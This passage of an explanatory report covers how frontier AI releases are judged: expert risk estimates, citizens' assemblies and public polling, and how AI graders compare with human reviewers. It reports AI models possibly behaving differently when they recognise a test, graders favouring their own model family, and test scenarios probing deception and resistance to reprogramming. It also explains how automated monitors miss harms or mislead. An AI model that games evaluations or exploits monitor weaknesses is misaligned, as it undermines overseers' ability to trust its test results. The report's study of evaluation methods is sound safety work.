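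A decision-maker can still use the estimates to choose what to investigate next. If two experts agree about a model's abilities but differ tenfold on the number of attackers, police records or intelligence about criminal groups might settle their disagreement, but another month of testing the model won't.

Even estimates from a much larger panel need to be treated with care. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025. The experts rated 24 kinds of risk, and for 18 of them the average estimate was at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments did nothing new. The average for dangerous capabilities was 21.5%.

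If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. The categories overlap, so the true combined figure would be lower, but the experts may not have noticed how high a combined risk their answers implied. The definition of catastrophe was also broad enough to include financial losses above $100 billion, while Murray and colleagues cite an estimate that cybercrime already costs hundreds of billions. Saeri and colleagues describe the numbers as expert beliefs, not as calibrated frequencies. The numbers are more useful for comparing risks than for deciding whether a particular model is safe enough.

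### Too few specialists

Good elicitation takes a lot of expert time. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts for its larger study, and nine took part. A single scenario could require each of them to make 50 estimates twice, over weeks or months. SaferAI had invited 20 experts to its pilot, and seven answered every question. It also tried using AI models to simulate experts, partly because people could not supply the thousands of estimates it wanted. A regulator that needed such a panel for every major release would soon be asking the same few people repeatedly.

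Many of those people would have ties to the companies, since Bloomfield's point about evaluators' careers applies equally to regulators and advisory panels. The choice can then seem to be between an expert with a conflict of interest and a novice without one.

One way to compare conflicted experts with unbiased novices is to calculate the typical error of a panel's average. If the n members of a panel share a bias of size b, and each also makes an independent random error of typical size s, that error is √(b² + s²/n). Suppose the experts all tend to understate a risk by 10 percentage points and have a random error of 5 points, while the novices have no shared bias but a random error of 30 points. One expert would typically be wrong by about 11 points and one novice by 30, but with nine people on each panel, both averages would typically be wrong by about 10.

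Adding more experts with the same conflict of interest barely helps, because they are all biased in the same direction. But the example makes novices look more reliable than they are, since they often share misconceptions. On a technical question, the expert with a conflict of interest is usually the better source, as long as someone else can check the answer.

Experts with a stake in the release could explain the evidence to a decision-maker who has none and who has enough technical training to question them. The decision-maker could also hear from experts with different interests, such as one who has worked with the developer and another who works for the hospitals or banks that would suffer an attack. This works best if the experts first write down what they expect a test to find, so that others can check their predictions.

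Superforecasters are another option, because they can judge probabilities without having worked in AI. Their forecasts were closer than virologists' to the result of the laboratory trial but further off than experts' on AI progress, so using both superforecasters and experts would be safer than choosing one group. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that academics, government agencies and civil society can also act as evaluators. Training more evaluators would help in the long run, but a model due for release next month has to be assessed by people who already have the skills.

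### Where expertise ends

Experts can estimate how much a safeguard reduces a risk. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its biology panel to imagine that AI had enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The median expert put the yearly risk of a major epidemic at 1.25%, falling to 0.4% if AI companies prevented jailbreaks and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders. A biologist is well placed to judge whether those figures are plausible, but has no special authority to decide whether a 0.4% risk is acceptable. Saeri and colleagues found that experts considered AI users and the general public most vulnerable to risks from AI, and developers and governments most responsible for addressing them.

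Value judgements can also enter expert work unnoticed. Saeri and colleagues put a million deaths and $100 billion of losses at the same threshold for a catastrophe, which implies $100,000 per death. Parry and colleagues used 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion, which implies $10 million per death, 100 times as much. Neither team was trying to put a price on life, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the harms at each level may not be equivalent. But a regulator that adopted either definition would also adopt its implied trade-off between money and lives, and knowing more about viruses or software would not help it choose between the two.

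## Should the public have a say, and how could it?

Several writers want the people exposed to a model's risks to help decide which of them are worth taking. Newman and colleagues argue that a broad part of society, including academia and civil society as well as government, should set and oversee the thresholds for intolerable risk. The case for involving the public has three premises:

1. Releasing a frontier model puts people at risk who have not agreed to it.
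2. How much risk is tolerable is a value judgement.
3. People who bear a risk should have a say in whether to accept it.

### What consent can and can't support

A chatbot can harm people who never accepted the company's terms, such as a patient whose hospital loses its computers to an attacker using the chatbot. Their lack of consent supports the claim that people should be able to influence the rules under which others endanger them, as voters can influence speed limits. It doesn't justify giving each person a veto, because a single refusal could then stop any release. Drivers also put pedestrians at risk without asking them, and the same veto would let one pedestrian close a road.

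Refusing a release can also endanger people without their consent. If the hospital could have used the model to repair its software, the refusal puts the patient at risk. The consent argument supports giving the patient a say in the decision, but it doesn't favour either release or refusal.

People who agree on the facts can still disagree about whether to release a model, because they have different values. Suppose a model would save 200 lives a year by speeding up medical research, but would also add a 1% chance each year of an attack that kills 10,000 people. Such attacks would kill 100 people a year on average. One person might accept the release because it would save more people than it would kill on average. Another might refuse because the people killed would not be the patients who benefited, or because they care more about avoiding a disaster than about saving more lives on average.

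### Competence, secrecy and speed

In practice people rarely agree on the facts, and someone who misunderstands them can make a poor judgement about values. When Verasight asked 1,690 US adults in June 2026 whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to determine whether a model was safe, 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion (*Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, 2026). The public was also much less accurate than experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 study.

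These are good reasons not to ask the public to estimate risks, but weaker reasons to exclude them from deciding how much risk to accept. A commerce secretary isn't a virologist either, and relies on advisers. Ordinary people could do the same if they had as much time and help.

Secrecy limits what members of the public could see. Explaining to 100 strangers exactly how a model helps with a pathogen could leak the method, and excluding everyone who failed a security check would make the group less representative. However, people can decide how much risk to tolerate without the laboratory details, because they mostly need to know how bad the harm could be, who would suffer it and how sure the experts are.

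Speed is a more serious problem. Lutnick acted against Fable 5 three days after its launch, and no group of citizens could have learned enough by then. DemocracyNext, which promotes decision-making by people chosen by lot, says deliberation could slow things down "just enough" to make decisions legitimate and take account of safety. That is reasonable for a planned release but not for an emergency. *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue, 2026) suggests that specialists diagnose urgent incidents and that an assembly set the limits of emergency action beforehand, so that officials can act quickly within them.

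### Which public, and why not its elected government?

A model from California can help someone attack a hospital in Kenya. If everyone who bears a risk should have a say, a panel of Americans is too narrow. *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, by the political theorist Landemore, proposes a worldwide consultation in three stages. First, AI models would question people through the big chatbot platforms, and a draft set of principles could be ready within months. Fewer people would then debate the draft with each other online. Finally, national assemblies would feed into a global one. Landemore compares the result to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments face consequences for ignoring.

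Landemore accepts that the first stage would reach an unrepresentative part of humanity. She also cites an investigation by The Economist, which compared 25 frontier models with a survey of values in 88 countries and found that the models' apparent values were often more extreme than the average respondent's. AI companies would also have a conflict of interest, because they would be running a consultation about what they may do. Landemore wants governments and the United Nations to take over the later stages, but by then the companies' models would have written the first draft.

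Another objection is that people in democracies already have a say, through the governments they elect. Regulators approve drugs without convening a citizens' assembly. Voters can remove a politician who makes a bad decision, but not someone chosen by lot.

This is a strong argument for giving elected legislators the last word, but a weaker one for thinking they already know what the public would accept, because voters choose a party for its views on taxes, wars and hospitals as well as AI. And although legislators have set the burden of proof for drugs, they haven't set a standard for how dangerous an AI model may be. A citizens' assembly could help them write one.

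### Ways to ask

| Method | How it works | What it can deliver | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion poll | A representative sample answers set questions | Broad preferences across a country | People may know little about the subject, and wording affects answers |
| Open consultation | Anyone can send in a view | Objections and ideas that officials missed | Organised groups can dominate |
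| Citizens' assembly | People chosen by lot hear from experts, deliberate and vote on proposals | A reasoned recommendation | Whoever picks the question and the experts has a lot of influence |
| Deliberative poll | A sample answers a poll, studies balanced briefings, talks in small groups, questions experts and answers again | A measure of how informed views differ from first impressions | Produces percentages, not a worked-out policy |
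| Public members on an expert board | A few non-specialists join in regular decisions | A say in individual and confidential cases | A handful of people can't represent a country |

Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls are mini-publics, groups of citizens chosen by lot who learn about an issue, deliberate and give a judgement. Mini-publics have typically had only tens or hundreds of members (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). A purely random panel of 40 would include nobody from a minority that makes up 1% of the population about two-thirds of the time (0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.67). Organisers can balance a panel by age, sex, education and region, but not by every characteristic.

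Mini-publics usually advise someone else. In 2017 an Irish assembly of 99 citizens recommended liberalising the country's abortion law, and 66% of voters approved the change in a referendum the next year. The voters gave the assembly's proposal its democratic authority.

Members of the public can hold more direct power. Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority licenses fertility clinics and embryo research. By law, its chair, deputy chair and at least half its members must be neither doctors nor scientists involved in that work. An AI regulator could have a similar board, which would judge individual releases on confidential evidence after hearing from the regulator's technical staff. Such a board would suit single decisions better than an assembly, though ministers could undermine it by appointing allies.

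### What AI companies did with public input

The best-documented exercise is Collective Constitutional AI, which Anthropic ran in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit. Anthropic trains Claude partly on a "constitution", a list of written principles for its behavior. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how the researchers asked 1,002 American adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. The sample was representative by age, gender, income and geography, except that it excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

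*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that such a process is a kind of majority rule. The researchers had tried to limit this problem by using software to divide participants into two groups based on how they voted, with roughly 65% in one and 35% in the other. They scored each statement by multiplying the share of the first group that agreed with it by the share of the second. If 90% of the larger group and 30% of the smaller one agreed, a statement would have about 69% support overall but score only 0.27, well below the cut-off of 0.723. A statement with 86% support in both groups would pass. This method protects a large minority that votes together, but not a small one scattered across both groups.

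The public's constitution shared about half its ideas with Anthropic's but put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people. Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The two models did about equally well at language and mathematics, but the public's model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard test.

The organisers had restricted the subject to a chatbot's values. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* reports that the statements they removed included a proposal to keep AI away from people with criminal records. The proposal may be a bad idea, but it concerns who should get access to a model, which is part of a deployment decision. Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution. Landemore complains that a small internal team wrote the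 new constitution the company published in January 2026, with advice from a few outside experts and the model itself, but without the public.

OpenAI began by funding outside experiments in democratic ways to decide what rules AI should follow. In *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), it offered ten $100,000 grants, and nearly 1,000 teams applied. Rappler reported that one winning team found 85% support among its participants for regularly expanding and updating a policy as AI's abilities develop. Landemore, who advised the programme, says it fell far short of what OpenAI's reach could have supported.

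For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank possible answers to sensitive requests. It compared their rankings with those of an AI model applying the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for how its models behave. The rankings matched about 80% of the time, though a different AI model might have interpreted the rules differently. OpenAI used the disagreements to draft changes to the rules, then adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. It did not check with participants that the drafts matched what they had meant, and it was less willing to change its highest-priority rules.

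Meta has run larger discussions with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. More than 6,300 people from 32 countries took part in a forum on harassment in virtual reality, according to Stanford CDDRL, and two forums on generative AI followed in 2023 and 2024. In November 2025, Meta held the *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* with partners including Microsoft and PayPal. There, 503 people from India and the United States discussed software that acts on a user's behalf. They were wary of using it for complex medical or financial tasks, but more open to it if users had to give final approval. Meta presents the findings as a way to learn what people expect and does not commit to following them.

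### Independent assemblies in 2025 and 2026

Universities and campaigners have organised their own exercises. In November 2025, 40 randomly selected residents of French-speaking Switzerland made 20 proposals, published in the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026). The proposals centred on privacy, transparency and meaningful human control.

A month earlier, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado took part in Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*. The organisers compared them with control groups of 273 and 67 people, which helps separate the effect of deliberation from other changes in opinion. The subject was a Colorado law on algorithms that make decisions about people in areas such as housing and work, rather than generative AI.

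Members of the AI Risk Inquiry deliberated for five weeks. Their first recommendation, published in Peace Magazine's *Project Save the World's "AI Risk Inquiry" Final Recommendations* (2026), was about the energy and water that data centres use, although the inquiry sounds closer to the question of releases.

None of these exercises, whether run by companies or others, gave participants the power to decide on or block the release of a frontier model. They are decent evidence that ordinary people can discuss AI sensibly and agree on how it should behave, but they did not test whether a mini-public can choose a tolerable level of catastrophic risk, which is a harder task.

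### Whom people trust to decide

Americans prefer independent experts for testing AI systems. In a nationally representative 2025 Gallup survey, reported in Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, 72% said independent experts should test and evaluate the systems before release, 48% said the government should, and 37% said each company should. These figures total more than 100%, so many people evidently wanted more than one tester.

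Americans would rather have the government than the companies approve frontier models. In Verasight's poll, 89% supported independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment, and 80% supported federal authority to block the release of a system "found to pose a risk". When the government and a company disagree about safety, 49% said the government should generally have the final say, 16% chose the company, and 35% weren't sure. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports that Democrats (53%) and Republicans (52%) were almost equally likely to want the government to have the final say.

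Every frontier model poses some risk. The hardest part of the decision is choosing how much is too much and who should judge whether a model exceeds that level, and the question about blocking didn't ask respondents about either. Wording can also change the answers. Verasight asked respondents about a plan to transfer half of AI companies' stock to a public fund, and told a random part of the sample that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed it. Among Republicans, support was 59% without his name and 48% with it.

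Other polls are less favorable to government. Fathom (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification organizations, found that 56% of Americans trusted independent experts to govern AI, 50% trusted technology companies and 35% trusted the federal government. This can be reconciled with Verasight's result, because someone can doubt that officials are competent and still want them to overrule a company in a dispute. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, asked who should determine its development. Technology companies came fourth, behind international scientific organizations, national regulators and independent scientific organizations.

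Trust in government may also depend on who is running it. Democrats have become more sceptical than Republicans of the government's ability to regulate AI, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). A body that outlasts changes of president might keep more people's trust than a cabinet secretary deciding alone.

### Where experts and the public disagree

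In Pew surveys from 2024, 56% of AI experts but only 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, The Next Web (2026) reports. Pew's experts were people who had written for or presented at AI conferences. They may have been more optimistic because they understood the technology better or because their careers depended on it. Experts who specialise in AI's dangers can be much more pessimistic, as the high estimates of catastrophic risk in Saeri and colleagues' survey suggest.

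The two groups were much closer on regulation. Pew found that 58% of the public and 56% of the experts worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far. People can therefore disagree about AI's overall promise and still want similar rules. But the questions were broad, so we can't tell from the answers whether either group would have approved a particular model.

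### Limits in advance, or a vote on each model?

A public vote on every release would work badly, although it would give people the most direct say. OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra about a month after its predecessor, and a company that kept up that pace would need about twelve votes a year. Most voters would have no time to study the evidence and could not see the sensitive parts. Companies could also spend heavily on advertising to win the vote. A yes-or-no ballot would also be a poor way to set conditions on a release, such as giving the model to 50 organisations first.

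Setting limits in advance avoids most of these problems. The process could work like this:

1. Legislators ask a mini-public how to weigh rare disasters against everyday benefits, and what should happen when tests are inconclusive.
2. Specialists who disagree with each other present the evidence and answer questions.
3. The mini-public recommends limits, and legislators adopt them or explain why not.
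4. A regulator turns the limits into tests and applies them to each model.
5. A later mini-public reviews whether officials respected the limits.

Xiyue considers assemblies well suited to setting values beforehand and reviewing officials' conduct afterwards. The weak point is applying those values to particular models. If citizens chose a maximum yearly risk of one in a million, no current test could show whether a model met it, so the regulator would still have a lot of discretion. Citizens could give clearer instructions about uncertainty. For example, they could decide whether a model should go to everyone, only to defenders, or to nobody when no one can tell whether it could break into a well-defended network. Officials could apply that decision without knowing the exact risk.

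*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a standing council of 100 randomly selected Americans, who would serve for two years after three months of training. The council would choose three model constitutions from a list. This would give it some practical power, because a company would have to adopt one of the three to win federal contracts that required it. CAISI would vet the constitutions before they reached the list, so it could influence the result. The council would govern how models behave, not whether a model that is good at hacking should be released, but a similar body could choose risk limits.

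Some people hope a public body could also help rival countries trust each other. Landemore and Tang (2026) argue in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* that evaluators who are engaged by the companies and judge models against the companies' own thresholds can't reassure a rival government. They propose a global citizens' assembly independent of both companies and governments. The assembly might make limits on frontier AI look fairer, but Washington and Beijing would first have to trust how it chose its members, and they would still need inspectors to check compliance.

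There is a case for consulting the public separately about publishing a very capable model's weights. Nobody can undo publication, so the limits that citizens set for ordinary releases may not fit. The developer could also keep offering the model through its own servers while a mini-public spent a few months on the question, so the delay would sacrifice much less than withholding the model altogether.

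## How do automated evaluators compare with human judges?

Testers have to check whether a model stays within the limits set for its release, and their tests can produce more text than people can read. METR and Redwood had this problem after the Hugging Face attack and used AI agents for much of their analysis. Such an agent is one kind of automated evaluator, which is software, usually an AI model, that runs tests on a model or grades its outputs.

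### How automated evaluators work

The simplest automated evaluator is a fixed test with known answers. Software puts the same questions to every model and compares the replies with an answer key, or runs the code a model has written and checks whether it works. This is cheap, and anyone with the test can repeat it. But a fixed test covers only what its makers thought of, and it can become less useful over time. Models may memorise the answers, as OpenAI suspected of GPT-6 Astra on ExploitBench, or score so close to the maximum that the results no longer show which model is better.

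A program can't detect many dangers, such as a reply that encourages a user's delusion, by matching text against an answer key. Researchers therefore use a second AI model as a grader, usually called a judge in the research literature. The grader reads the transcript and a rubric (a written list of criteria), then returns a verdict or a score.

A more ambitious kind of automated evaluator also creates the test. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes a free tool that does this. A researcher writes a few sentences about a situation. The model might be a financial adviser, for instance, that reads in a client's file that its owners will reprogram it tomorrow to push risky investments. The tool then does most of the work:

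1. An "auditor" model invents the details, plays the user and simulates tools such as a file system.
2. The auditor adapts to what the tested model does. It can also rewind the conversation and try another approach.
3. A grader picks out the relevant passages and scores the transcript on up to 36 criteria, such as deceiving the user.
4. The researcher reads the most worrying transcripts and revises the instructions.

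Petri searches for problems, and a companion tool, *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), measures how common a known problem is. After a researcher specifies a behaviour, Bloom generates and runs many scenarios that might bring it out, then reports how often the model scored at least seven out of ten for it. To check the tool, Gupta and colleagues instructed models to show ten odd traits and compared them with ordinary versions. Bloom distinguished the two for nine traits. The exception was self-promotion, and when the researchers read the transcripts, they found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as much.

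### What human testers do

People also test models in several ways. In red-teaming, they try to make a model misbehave or to get past its safeguards. A skilled attacker can notice something odd and abandon the original plan to pursue it. In expert grading, specialists judge a model's answers. A virologist, for example, might spot that a convincing set of instructions would fail in a laboratory. In a controlled trial, researchers give the model to some people but not others and compare what the two groups achieve.

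Automated evaluators can take over parts of red-teaming and grading, but they can't replace controlled trials, because trials measure what people do. In the trial with 153 novices, a grader might have rated the models' laboratory advice highly, yet people with AI completed the full set of tasks no more often than people without it. Simulated users are also a poor substitute for real ones. When Anthropic compared messages from Petri's auditor with real chats, the auditor's messages contained 5.8 times as many questions per message and the word "curious" 233 times as often.

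Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. This problem affects both human and automated testers, so switching from one to the other doesn't solve it.

### Agreement and accuracy

Researchers usually check an automated evaluator by comparing its verdicts with those of human judges. The simplest measure is the share of cases on which they agree, but it can mislead when one verdict is much more common than the other. If 90 of 100 transcripts are harmless, an evaluator that never flags anything will agree with a perfect human judge on 90 of them.

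Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p₀ is the share of cases on which two raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label, then

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose a person and a grader each flag ten of the 100 transcripts, and six of these are flagged by both. They agree on 92, because both flag six and neither flags 86. Chance alone would give an agreement rate of 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, so kappa is (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.56. The grader that never flags anything has a kappa of 0.

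A grader that agrees perfectly with human judges (a kappa of 1) may still be inaccurate, because the judges may be wrong or may be judging something other than danger. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labelled thousands of responses to harmful requests. They were instructed to judge whether the model had tried to comply, not whether its answer would work, so malicious code that didn't run could still count as harmful. That is a sensible way to study refusals, but even if a grader matched those labels perfectly, a decision-maker still wouldn't know how much real help the model had given an attacker.

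### How closely graders match people

AI graders became popular after *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) found that strong models agreed with people about which chatbot answer was better more than 80% of the time, roughly as often as human experts agreed with each other. The study measured preferences, and safety can be harder to judge.

On clear yes-or-no questions about safety, recent automated graders agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), where people and a grader judged whether responses broke a particular rule, kappa was 0.71 between the grader and people and 0.76 among people. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), where raters labelled final answers as safe or unsafe, kappa was higher between graders and people (0.74) than among people (0.68). These samples were small (30 and 80 items),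 so neither difference means much.

Results vary more in medicine. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of published studies, found a median kappa of 0.78 between automated graders and experts. It also describes a grader that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time, so someone could make it look more reliable by reporting only the first figure.

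A grader's agreement with humans can also vary widely between criteria. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested three graders on replies to users with signs of psychosis. Their overall agreement with a human consensus, measured by kappa, was 0.56, 0.68 and 0.75, but agreement on individual criteria ranged from 0.34 to a perfect 1.00. A developer's overall score could therefore hide a criterion that the grader handles badly.

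Human experts sometimes disagree too much to be a reliable standard for judging automated evaluators. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists used the same rubric to rate 360 AI responses about mental health on eight factors. The researchers calculated how much of the variation in ratings came from differences between the responses rather than between the raters, on a scale where 1 is perfect and researchers usually want at least 0.40. The psychiatrists scored between 0.09 and 0.30, and they disagreed most about suicide and self-harm.

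In interviews, the psychiatrists explained their ratings consistently but had different priorities. One put immediate safety first, another wanted to keep the user engaged, and another gave more weight to the user's culture. Averaging their scores could produce a score none of them would defend. More training might reduce such disagreement, but part of it is about values. If an automated grader copied the average, readers of its report would not see this difference in values.

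Agreement also depends on the form of the question. Two people who rated AI refusals for *PsychoSafe* (2026) agreed closely on two yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the model had refused (kappas of 0.85 and 0.89), but much less on two criteria with a five-point scale (0.20 and 0.29). Some of the drop occurs because kappa treats small disagreements the same as large ones. On both five-point scales, the AI grader also gave higher average scores than either person, by up to 0.94 points. Testers who want reliable grades should ask narrow yes-or-no questions where they can, although some important qualities of a response won't fit that form.

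### The wording of the instructions

An automated grader's verdict depends on how its instructions are phrased. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) tested 12 versions of the instructions for one grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, all with the same definition of harm. The grader assessed six models' answers to 400 harmful requests.

The grader called between 13.3% and 37.5% of DeepSeek V3's answers harmful, depending on the version of the grading instructions. Small changes in phrasing had more effect than deliberate differences in method. For example, the grader was stricter when the instructions described it as a "seasoned content safety specialist" than when they described it as a "senior AI safety evaluator".

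Suppose a rule let a company release a model only if fewer than 20% of its answers were harmful. DeepSeek V3 would pass under three of the 12 versions of the instructions and fail under nine, so whoever wrote the instructions could decide the outcome without changing the model or the 20% limit.

However, some results varied much less. GPT-4.1's rate changed by only 2.1 percentage points, and DeepSeek V3 ranked as the least safe model under every version. Rates for requests about chemical and biological dangers varied by 4.3 points, compared with 39.6 for copyright, where people also disagree about what counts as harm. But 4.3 points is still large when the average rate is 5.5%. Zhang had no human labels and so couldn't determine which version was right.

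Some of the variation might occur because graders give inconsistent verdicts even when the instructions stay the same. *JudgeSense* (2026) allowed for this by comparing each of 25 graders with its own repeated verdicts on identical instructions. Rewording the instructions still reduced agreement on all four tasks, most on the one with a graded scale.

A tester can reduce the problem by settling on the wording before seeing any results, publishing it, and reporting the range of scores from several versions of it. If the decision changes between versions, people should read the disputed answers.

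### Do graders favour their own work?

AI graders can be too generous to their own answers. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested this with programming problems, where software could check whether the code worked. GPT-5 was the most accurate of 12 graders, with 97% of its verdicts correct, but it was about 20 times as likely to pass its own faulty code as faulty code from unrelated models.

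On medical conversations, where there is no such check, GPT-5 rated itself about four points higher than a panel of graders did. In another test, a majority vote of graders from five model families reduced self-preference but didn't remove it.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that a model unable to solve a problem may also be unable to recognise a wrong answer, and so may approve its own without favouring it. To distinguish this from self-preference, they replaced the grader's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and checked whether the grader became less generous. When they reproduced four earlier studies, most of the apparent self-preference disappeared under this comparison, and only about half of the results remained statistically significant.

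Those studies used mostly older models, so they don't disprove the results for GPT-5, but they do suggest that researchers have overstated how common the bias is. The alternative explanation is also worrying for safety testing, because a grader no more capable than the model it assesses may miss subtle faults no matter which model produced them.

### Why more graders add less than they seem to

An obvious remedy for one unreliable grader is to use several and take a vote. This works well if they make different mistakes, but AI graders often make the same ones. If n graders have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, they provide roughly as much information as this number of independent graders:

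n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) created ten graders by giving five models two sets of instructions each, then had them choose the better of two responses. The graders' errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so the ten together provided only about as much evidence as 3.5 independent graders.

Stronger models were more accurate but shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, were each right 91–93% of the time on a general set of comparisons, and the correlation between their errors was 0.56. Two graders that are each wrong 8% of the time would both be wrong in 0.64% of cases if their errors were independent, but in about 4.8% with a correlation of 0.56.

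On a set of safety comparisons, the same three models were right only 71% of the time on average. Their majority vote was right 68% of the time, so combining their votes brought no benefit. Adding weaker models to a panel gave more independent information, but on the general set the three strongest still did better without them.

Switching to a different type of automated judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary AI graders with decision models, which are cheaper and faster, and found that both tended to make mistakes in the same places. It tested only two decision models, too few to settle the question.

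AI graders can all agree and still be wrong. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that on some types of request, graders almost always agreed with each other and consistently disagreed with people. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that using AI models to grade other models' grading can amplify a shared preference, such as one for fluent answers over accurate ones. People can share errors too, for example when experts have the same conflict of interest, but a specialist from another field is more likely to add a different view than another similar model is.

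### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate grader produces mostly false alarms if harm is rare enough. Suppose a company runs a grader on a million transcripts, of which one in 10,000 is harmful. The grader catches 95% of the harmful transcripts and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It therefore flags 95 harmful transcripts and 9,999 harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
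| Flagged | 95 | 9,999 | 10,094 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 989,901 | 989,906 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 flags (0.94%) are correct. A company that suspended every flagged user would punish more than 100 innocent people for each guilty one, so people have to review the flags first. The grader still saves reviewers a lot of time. At five minutes per transcript, reviewing the flags would take about 840 hours, while reading all one million transcripts would take more than 83,000.

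The same grader's flags would be much more reliable in a test made up of dangerous requests. If one transcript in ten were harmful, 91% of the flags would be correct. If a developer validates a grader on such a test and then uses it to monitor ordinary traffic, a far larger share of its flags will be false alarms than the validation suggested.

A second automated grader could check the flags before people see them. If it had the same error rates as the first but made its mistakes independently, about 47% of the flags that both graders raised would be correct. If it repeated half of the first grader's false alarms, under 2% would be correct.

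People who review only the flagged transcripts won't see the five harmful ones that the grader missed. A random sample of 1,000 of the others would have only about a 0.5% chance of including one of the five. It would be better to plant transcripts known to be harmful and count how many the grader catches. Airports test their staff in a similar way by adding images of weapons to X-rays of luggage. But this method tests the grader only on the kinds of harm that someone thought to plant.

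### Deferring to the machine

Human review protects against an automated evaluator's errors only if the reviewers judge independently. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% of the time when it was wrong. Even the most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

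Safety reviewers read transcripts rather than scans, but they face similar pressures. A reviewer with hundreds of cases has little time to question a high-confidence score. More than 100 false alarms for every real one could also cause the opposite mistake, because a reviewer who has dismissed the last 100 flags may dismiss the next without reading it properly.

As a precaution, reviewers could write down their own verdicts on at least some transcripts before seeing the grader's, as experts in structured elicitation make separate first estimates. The company would save less time, but it would find out whether its reviewers were correcting the grader or approving its verdicts regardless.

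### When a developer's model grades its next one

Developers use existing AI models to assess the newer models that may replace them. Anthropic says it has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. Petri can use models from any company as the auditor or grader, but Anthropic tuned the grading instructions for its own Claude Opus 4.1.

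A developer has good technical reasons to use its own model as a grader. It knows the model well and can run it on confidential material without sending that material to a competitor. In Gupta and colleagues' comparison of 11 graders, Claude Opus 4.1's scores also came closest to human scores on 40 transcripts, with a correlation of 0.86. But Gupta's team had refined the grading instructions by studying mistakes made by this model and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came second. Other companies' models might have done better if the instructions had been refined for them in the same way.

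A grader may be lenient towards models from its own family. Anthropic tested for this in Petri's first release by having five models, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, take turns as auditor and grader. It found slight evidence of bias. GPT-5 rated OpenAI's models as less misaligned than the other graders did, while its scores for other companies' models were closer to theirs. Pombal and colleagues also found that graders can favour models from their own family, so a developer should include graders from other companies, even though graders from different companies make some of the same errors.

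Anthropic has handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people will see the results as neutral. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* describes the current version as a collaboration with the red team of Britain's AI Security Institute. The handover means Anthropic no longer controls the tool that others use to test its models, but a developer that runs Petri on its own model still chooses the scenarios, the grader and the wording, and each choice can change the score. An outside evaluator could make those choices instead, or at least repeat the test with different ones.

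### Which tasks to hand over

| | Automated evaluators | People |
|---|---|---|
| Cost and speed | Quick to set up and repeat, though large investigations can be expensive | Slow, and specialists are scarce |
| Coverage | Many variations on situations that someone has described | Fewer cases, in more depth |
| Consistency | Depends on the model and the wording | Good on simple questions, sometimes poor on difficult ones |
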